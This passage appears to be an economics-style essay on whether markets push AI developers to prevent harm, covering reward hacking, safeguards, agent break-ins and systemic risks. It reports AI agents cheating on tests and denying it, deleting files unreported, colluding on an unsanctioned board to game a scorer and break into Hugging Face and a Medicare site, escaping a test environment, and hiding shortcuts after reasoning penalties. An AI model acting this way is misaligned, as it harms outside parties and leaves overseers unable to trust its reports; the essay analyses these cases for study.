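More recent tests of reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to get a good score without doing the job properly, show large differences between developers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tasks it had given to five leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A customer therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

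In December the safety firm Gray Swan published its own comparison of how often AI agents cheat, based on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space but deleted a large file another team was still using and ended the task without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

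Those rates give the optimists some support. Businesses want agents that do the work honestly, and OpenAI had the best result five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for ways to pass a test. But the comparison doesn't show whether pressure from customers was the reason. Companies selling into the same market also had very different results, which suggests that honesty depends heavily on what a developer does. Some of the gap may reflect capability, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line.

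Reducing this kind of cheating could also protect outsiders. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If so, customers who buy an agent that doesn't cut corners may also be reducing a danger they have never considered, provided the training removes the tendency to cheat and doesn't just hide it.

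### How buyers find out

Optimists can reply that Akerlof's buyer meets a stranger's car once, whereas businesses use AI every day and can change supplier. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that a customer will meet it at least once in *n* tasks is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

A fault that affects one task in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300 tasks, so a business that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day will probably discover it on the first day. For a fault that affects one task in a million, the same business would need about 3 million tasks, or eight years, to have the same chance of seeing it.

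Customers can learn much faster together. If 10,000 businesses each gave the agent 1,000 tasks a day, the one-in-a-million fault would appear about ten times a day. Selling identical copies makes this shared learning possible, but only if people recognise the failures, trace them to the model and tell one another. A track record also becomes less useful when the product changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so a customer's experience in June might be a poor guide to the model it was using in December.

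Expert customers can act before an accident happens. A bank, for example, can try several models on its own past cases, hire specialists to attack them and demand compensation in the contract if the chosen model fails. Smaller customers benefit when a large one forces a developer to fix a fault in a model they all use. They benefit less when the large customer tests the model for a different use. For example, a law firm may confirm that a model cites real cases without checking how it talks to a lonely teenager.

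Independent testers can help customers who have no experts. InternetUA reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, and that Gray Swan's tracker is meant partly to help businesses assess the risks of particular models. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one that tests whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Publicity spreads what customers and testers discover. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day because anyone could read its remarks and see which company was responsible.

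These methods work best for harms that are frequent, quick and traceable. When an agent deletes files, a chatbot insults shoppers or a research tool invents court rulings, somebody sees the failure and can complain to the supplier. Buyers can see the damage and compare it with a competitor's results without understanding how the model works.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare but very expensive. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without an accident, the customer can be about 95% confident that the accident rate is below 0.3%. That is reassuring if an accident costs $100. If an accident costs $10m, a rate of 0.3% would mean an average loss of $30,000 per task. The customer would need a far longer record to rule that out, and nobody can build one for a disaster that could happen only once.

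Markets also do less to prevent harms that appear late, because the company has already made its sales. An agent may write software with a security flaw that criminals discover two years later, or a chatbot may gradually make someone dependent on it. By then the developer has replaced the model, and the harm has more possible causes.

Hidden faults are the hardest case, because the usual response to a visible fault can make them worse. In one scenario that worries AI safety researchers, models start to do something like shoddy accounting, and developers penalise them in training whenever they catch it. Recorded misconduct falls, and governments require everyone to use the same training. Businesses have good reason to buy the models with cleaner records, and they trust them with more of the economy. But some models have learned to avoid getting caught, and nobody discovers this until those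 models control enough to do catastrophic damage.

A small experiment shows part of this sequence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty on a model's written reasoning reduced its talk of shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This falls well short of a plan to deceive anyone. Testers can still catch unmentioned shortcuts by examining the finished work, but customers often can't, because many use AI for work they have neither the time nor the knowledge to check.

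## What companies have done when only outsiders were at risk

If AI companies cared only about sales, none would buy a measure that protects only outsiders. The company in the $400m example buys none, and outsiders suffer the full $300m of harm. In 2026, however, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI both gave up sales or performance to make it harder for people to attack outsiders with their models.

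### Keeping a hacking tool off the market

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, notes that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into computers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access only to a small group of security firms and makers of critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised up to $100m in usage credits and $4m for groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

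The restriction protected everyone who uses that software, most of whom had never bought anything from Anthropic. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales before releasing a version with safeguards on 9 June. The loss may have been modest. Even in June, the company planned to include the new version in subscriptions for only two weeks unless it had computing capacity to spare, and a company that can't serve every willing customer loses less by turning some away.

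Some people suspected a publicity stunt. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread in which users asked whether the talk about Mythos was hype or marketing. Commenters recalled GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had announced but withheld over safety concerns. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model had become at finding them in practice. Anthropic did not invent the danger, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

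Customers also had something to gain. A company that makes an operating system suffers if criminals find the system's flaws first, so it will pay for a head start. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as the version Anthropic released in June. Project Glasswing was partly an ordinary sale of security to companies that badly needed it, and the public benefited because people use those companies' software.

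### Turning away paying customers

The June version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for vetted partners. To make Fable 5 safe for general sale, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

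In a hypothetical case where the weaker model's answers made those sessions half as valuable to customers, a fallback rate of 5% would reduce the product's total value by 2.5%, or $25m for every $1bn of sales. The loss would vary widely between customers. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist might find Fable 5 no better than the old model for most of her work.

Anthropic also began to keep all business traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Companies with confidential data have reason to dislike this. According to the developer newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the policy while still selling the model to customers.

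The classifiers also look for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic says it worries that competitors could release the copied abilities without safeguards, but stopping distillation also protects its own business, so it would have a reason to stop competitors even if they were careful.

Demand also gave Anthropic a reason to invest in the other safeguards. It had said in April that it would sell models of this class widely only when it had strong enough protection against misuse, so building that protection faster would let it earn money from the model sooner. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that companies will invest in alignment when they can't release a product without it. But customers did not set the condition,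 and many of them would have bought the model without classifiers.

On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

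Fear of regulation explains this second tightening well. It explains the April decision less well, because that decision came two months before the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers in this way. Anthropic now wants the government to write rules for the whole industry and apply them equally, which would put the same costs on its competitors.

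Customers pressed for changes that suited them. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a more intelligent model is no longer enough and that companies must also address customers' concerns.

### Biological weapons

Safeguards against biological weapons are more widespread. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

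Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it began sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to let a small number of approved researchers use Fable 5 without the biology restrictions.

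A pandemic would hurt a company's customers along with everyone else, but each customer has little reason to pay for prevention. Suppose safeguards lower the chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000, and a pandemic would cost each of a company's 100,000 business customers $50m. The safeguards are then worth $5,000 to each customer and $500m to all of them together. But a customer that switches to a supplier without safeguards keeps nearly all of the protection, because other customers' suppliers still provide it, and also gets answers to biology questions that the safeguards would block.

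### Removing a skill before giving the model away

Classifiers do little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. A developer that wants to limit hacking has to reduce the model's own hacking ability. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters introduced in October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training text and practice tasks while trying to preserve general coding skill. It said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

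Moonshot tested the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills by training a similar version without the cuts. The results below come from Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws, as reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
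| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so an attacker who replaced K3 with the released K3.1 Pro would still have a far better tool. An attacker could choose DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's cuts lowered the best open-weight score in the table from 90.5% to 85.7%. That drop of 4.8 points is about half of the 9.5 points K3.1 Pro lost.

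The commercial sacrifice appears small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The customers most likely to miss the lost skill are those who test their own software for flaws, which Moonshot itself cites as a benefit of open models.

Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. A week before the new release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal probably came too late to affect training, though Moonshot may have expected something like it.

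### What moved the companies

The founders and staff may have wanted to protect people, as Amodei's account of Anthropic suggests. This explanation best fits the biology safeguards, which frustrate scientists who are paying customers and give each customer almost no benefit. But a company that wanted a reputation for caution could have made the same choice. Telling the motives apart would require cases where a company made a sacrifice that outsiders were unlikely to notice, and Anthropic and Moonshot publicised all of these measures.

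Measures that protect only outsiders can still win a company customers by improving its reputation. If a bank prefers to deal with a company known for restraint, Anthropic gains business by protecting outsiders. This gives Anthropic a reason to choose measures that the bank will hear about and to keep them cheap enough that the bank stays. But a precaution can easily lose a company goodwill instead, as the Microsoft episode shows.

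Political pressure explains more of Moonshot's decision and of Anthropic's changes in June. Project Glasswing owes the most to customers who were possible victims. None of these motives depends closely on the total harm to outsiders, so they can lead a company to act without doing enough. Anthropic left at least 95% of sessions unaffected, and Moonshot kept its coding score close to the leader's. Neither company tried a measure that would have halved its sales, though such a measure might have been worthwhile for society.

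### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills partly for safety, using the results to decide what safeguards its products needed. In July 2026 the tests harmed outsiders. OpenAI had given the agents being tested fewer safeguards than its public products have, and had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They quickly found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find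 information about the test.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. None of these victims had any part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the events did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked.

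OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the company rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and then resumed testing. The leaders responsible for the security response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

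These facts fit the theory that companies neglect harm to outsiders, but they don't prove it. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, so even a company that cared only about itself would have had good reason to contain them. OpenAI seems to have misjudged the danger to everyone, including itself, and it wasn't alone. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

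Afterwards OpenAI spent heavily on prevention even though its customers had lost nothing directly. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, postponed training runs and the release of Astra, and put more computing power into monitoring. It had its own losses to avoid, and it faced bad publicity, questions from state attorneys general and then, in November, a lawsuit from California.

### Medicare, and the cost of not knowing

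A month before the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public information. Documents the government later gave to parliament date the breach to 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

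OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew about it. It sent the news to an email address where the public reports security problems. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

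The direct harm was small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the agent reached no personal information, and that the deputy prime minister described what it did reach as "not particularly sensitive". The delay matters more for the theory, because a company's reputation can't suffer from something nobody has heard about. A customer whose agent deletes a file can see the damage and complain that day, but the Australian government wasn't a party to the research task and didn't know it had anything to complain about. It depended on OpenAI to provide the evidence against itself.

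The incident became public in late September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". A week earlier, the company had announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave.

### Sexual images of people who never agreed to them

In both break-ins the agents did something nobody had asked for, but a system can also harm an outsider by doing what its user asks, as when it makes a sexual image of a real person, which is Korinek and Balwit's example. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed or nearly so.

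When people used Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, X first limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but kept the tool available to the users who brought in money, and the British prime minister's office objected that it turned the feature into a premium service. Within days X said it would stop the account from making such edits for anyone, including subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere were investigating.

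Preventing this harm is technically similar to what companies already do, since the same kinds of filter can keep pornography out of an office assistant. But some customers would pay to have the filter removed. Governments gave X a reason to act, which its sales had not done.

### When a rival gives the same skill away

In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks matching the previous months' warnings. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" over the autumn in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that attackers were adapting software designed to test an organisation's defences, and either combining it with cheap, capable open models or buying illegally resold access to hosted ones.

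The attackers are customers, and their victims are outsiders. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers could now take minutes to find a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

No single careful developer can prevent this. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated how long freely available models take to match the best closed ones in this field. At that pace, if a company withheld a model with a typical new skill in April, anyone could download a model with the same skill by about November. Mythos Preview could take longer to match because it was ahead of the trend.

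An earlier test shows what attackers get when an open model catches up. British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the US standards agency NIST. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, seven weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and ranked it behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it compared.

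Suppose criminals would do $10m of damage a month with a certain hacking skill, or $360m over three years. One company's model has the skill, and the company withholds it throughout, but an equally good open model appears after six and a half months. The company's restraint prevents $65m of damage, or 18% of the total. After that, it loses sales and protects almost nobody, so even a company that cared about outsiders would have little reason to keep withholding the skill. If another closed model with weak safeguards arrived after two months, the restraint would prevent only $20m of damage.

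The delay prevents more damage if defenders use it to repair software. If they repaired enough in those months to halve the later damage, withholding the skill would prevent $212.5m of damage, or 59% of the total. Project Glasswing made sense because it gave the model to people who could fix flaws while keeping it from others. A delay offers fewer opportunities to prepare for biological weapons, because a government can't prepare everyone for a new disease in half a year the way a software company can send out an update.

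Moonshot's choice to leave out cyberattack material matters more than the same choice by a closed company, because anyone can download an open model. But it will only work if other developers of open models do the same. If the next open model includes the material, attackers will use that model, and Moonshot's will merely be less useful to people testing their own systems.

The table sets out the main risks in these cases and what the companies did about them.

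| Risk | Who is harmed | Do customers gain from prevention? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals hack with a powerful closed model | People and organisations that rely on flawed software | Software makers and their users do; security researchers lose useful answers | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, then had a weaker model answer Fable 5's cybersecurity requests |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Potentially everyone | Slightly, as members of the public; biologists lose useful answers | Several companies added safeguards; Anthropic extended its own to most biology and chemistry |
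| Criminals hack with an open-weight model | Mostly organisations with weak security | Some do, as possible victims; those testing their own software lose a useful skill | Moonshot removed training material, cutting its model's score from 90.5% to 81% |
| AI agents escape from a test | Hugging Face, other outside firms and OpenAI itself | Not directly in this case | OpenAI missed early warnings, then delayed training and a release and strengthened its monitoring |
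| An agent breaks into a website during a research task | The Australian government | Little, unless the break-in causes them trouble too | OpenAI found the breach in a later review and reported it 83 days after it happened |
| Users make sexual images of real people | The people pictured | No, and some lose a feature they want | X limited the tool to subscribers, then announced a block for everyone |

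## Effects that no single product causes

People harmed by a systemic effect usually can't name one company responsible because the harm comes from many systems together, whereas Hugging Face and the women whose pictures Grok altered could each name one.

Suppose 100 banks use the same AI model to judge risk, and its blind spots add a 1% yearly chance of a crisis costing $500bn, or $5bn of expected harm a year. A bank could switch to an independent model for an extra $5m a year. If the danger falls in proportion to the number of banks that switch, each switch prevents $50m of expected harm a year. But even if the banks shared the whole cost of a crisis equally, the bank that switched would save itself only $500,000 a year, so it keeps the shared model.

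With an ordinary externality, one company with a conscience can protect the people its own product would have hurt. But a systemic effect may occur only above a threshold. If the crisis can happen whenever more than half the banks share the model, one bank achieves nothing by dropping it alone, so even a bank that cared about everyone equally would have no reason to pay the $5m. Fifty banks could remove the danger for $250m, but only if they acted together. The threshold also makes it hard to sue, because a shopkeeper ruined by the crisis can't show that any one bank's choice made a difference.

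### When everyone makes the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same algorithm, much as farmers in a region may all plant the same crop. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the people who could repay a loan. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they use identical models. The table shows what would happen to a million good applicants who each tried every lender.

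| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Applicants rejected at least once | about 651,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 100,000 |

A lender that compares models on accuracy sees no difference between the two columns. The people who are shut out would value a lender that judged them differently, but they don't choose the software lenders use.

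Institutions can also hurt themselves by using the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm will choose the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

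An invented case shows how this happens. One of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A firm's own staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
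|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate then falls from 44% to 42.5%, and her chance of getting a job falls from 88% to 85%. This happens because both firms miss her when the shared algorithm ranks her last, whereas two separate groups of staff would give her two chances to be noticed.

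The loss in this example is small, and later theory suggests that such losses often will be. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a result that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings produce at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, and usually much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

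### How alike the models are

Institutions could buy from different developers, but this protects them only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the overlap.

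More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Customers reward accuracy, so ordinary competition may be making the models more alike while improving each one.

The researchers also simulated firms that used AI to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Using different models helped a great deal, but much less than independent judgement would have. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

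*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that coding assistants appear to be standardising the style of code, but people's overall approaches to problems remain diverse.

### The case for sharing a model

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whether firms use one algorithm or many. The same reasoning applies roughly to loans. In the example with ten lenders, independent errors allow all million applicants to borrow, while identical errors allow only 900,000. But if the lenders have only enough money for 900,000 loans, 100,000 people will be left without one in either case, and the choice of algorithms affects only which people those are.

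Applicants can even benefit from a shared algorithm. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all the firms used the same model, because a person one firm liked had offers from the others too. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

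Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared model's faults may also be easier to find and correct. Suppose ten lenders use separate models, each with one fault, and each lender takes five months to discover its own. That adds up to 50 lender-months of faulty decisions. If they instead share one model and their pooled complaints expose its fault within a month, the total is at most 10 lender-months, and one update corrects the fault for all ten.

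Diversity has a clearer advantage when nothing stops everyone from choosing the same option. For example, if a good new restaurant gets two bad reviews on the only recommendation service, people may stop going and never discover that the reviews were wrong. With ten separate services, at least one will probably keep sending customers. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information and always choose what looks best are more likely to miss the best option than people split into separate groups. They add that real platforms reduce this problem by showing some less proven options.

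They also expect competition to restore some diversity, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. This may work less well when AI agents make the choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people diverged when a game rewarded them for differing, but language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own simulated freight market, AI agents acting as shippers agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions.

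Being able to correct a fault everywhere at once helps only if there is time to find it. Other banks can absorb the business of ten banks that fail in different years, but there may be a crisis if all ten fail on the same day.

### What financial authorities fear

Firms that rank applicants identically still have to hire different people, because each person can accept only one job, but every investment fund can try to sell the same bond in the same hour.

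Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examined this danger in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the whole financial system. They list five sources of systemic risk: assets that banks can't sell quickly enough to repay depositors, institutions holding the same investments, close links between institutions, services with no substitute, and heavy borrowing. They think similar AI models could worsen four of the five. Institutions could end up with the same exposures, react to a shock in the same way, and all abandon a model at once when they discovered it was faulty.

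Existing AI laws mostly protect individuals, and Cecchetti and colleagues say that such rules are not enough for most of these risks. A model could treat every borrower fairly and still lead every bank to take the same risk. Cecchetti and colleagues think financial regulators' existing tools, such as capital requirements and automatic trading halts, will probably be enough if regulators adjust them.

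Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. His August 2026 letter, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), discusses the risks from the most advanced AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

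The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in November, when the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers increases operational risk. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a study in the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), found that institutions could share a risk even when they used AI for different tasks. For instance, a bank that uses a model to assess loans and a bank that uses it to detect fraud would both lose the service if the provider's data centre failed. Buying different models would not help if they all ran in that data centre.

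These are warnings about possible crises rather than measurements of past ones. Cecchetti and colleagues identify which features of AI could worsen which weaknesses but don't estimate by how much. The ECB study calls for better data on how financial firms use AI.

### When agents interact

AI systems can also do harm together when they follow different rules and each works as its owner wants. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each has an AI agent that limits its losses. The first agent sells if the price has fallen 1%, the second if it has fallen 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. A fall of 1% sets off the first agent, whose sale sets off the second, until all ten have sold and the price is down 11%. If each sale lowered the price by only half a point, the first sale would take the fall to 1.5%, and the second agent would never sell.

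A supplier that tested one of these agents alone would find nothing wrong with it. A fund would not gain by buying an agent that waits longer to sell, because it would get a lower price.

Fast automated trading has already contributed to sudden price falls called flash crashes, including one in American share futures on 6 May 2010. Cecchetti and colleagues say these crashes have done limited damage so far because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of the financial system.

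Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes ECB researchers' simulations of AI agents in financial markets. Some agents that had learned by trial and error acted together in a way that resembled a bank run, partly because bad outcomes had taught them to avoid risk. Agents based on language models were less coordinated but harder to predict. Even with identical instructions, they often made different assumptions about the market. The researchers thought these differences could cause another kind of instability, so diversity among agents doesn't guarantee a stable market.

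An older experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), tested whether AI agents could share a resource. Five agents fished a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit. The agents could talk to one another. If each caught 10 tonnes a month, the stock would recover every time and each agent would have 120 tonnes after a year. If each took 20 tonnes in the first month, no fish would be left.

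Only the most capable models kept the resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Many agents failed to work out how their choices would affect the group over time, so they served their own owners badly too. Today's models are much more capable and might avoid that mistake. But an agent that understands the problem may still overfish if it expects the others to, because they will take any fish it leaves.

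In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of real agents worked together to do harm. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face knew which company to blame. If 700 companies had each owned one of the agents, each could have said that the attack would have happened without it.

### A gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, those institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

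For example, a state funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. A state funded by oil can neglect them, and one funded by taxes on automated companies might do the same. Automation would also weaken strikes. A strike by workers who do 60% of a country's work brings the economy to a halt, but if they do only 2%, it may cause little disruption.

Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in others. For example, companies with few human workers could lobby for laws that make it easier to replace more people. The process might eventually become irreversible. Yet each purchase along the way could make sense for the buyer. A company saves money by automating an office, and a minister gets better advice from an AI system than from an official. The price of the system doesn't include the small reduction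 in everyone else's bargaining power.

The argument resembles Critch's production web. Christiano's reply, that aligned AI systems would warn and help their owners, also applies here. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians compete for their votes.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer both points. An adviser can warn each owner but can't make all of them stop, and pensioners' votes count because of institutions that still depend on human officials, soldiers and judges. Even so, their argument holds only if governments fail to act for many years while people still have the power to make them act. That could happen, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it is likely.

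Some evidence suggests that people are delegating more to AI, but the permanent loss of influence is still a prediction. EconoTimes cites an Anthropic index in which automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai in January 2025 to 39% in August. The index figures cover only one product, and a person who delegates her bookkeeping to AI may have more time for politics.

### Why job losses are different

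Bengio and colleagues include labour market effects and risks to human autonomy among AI's systemic risks. But a lost job differs from the other harms because someone else's gain may fully offset the loss.

If competition from AI forces a translator to cut the fee she charges a publisher from $50,000 a year to $35,000 for the same work, she loses $15,000 and the publisher saves $15,000. Money moves from one to the other, and none is lost overall. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on others that works through prices. By contrast, a factory that saves $1,000 by dumping waste in a river may do $15,000 of damage, which leaves society $14,000 poorer.

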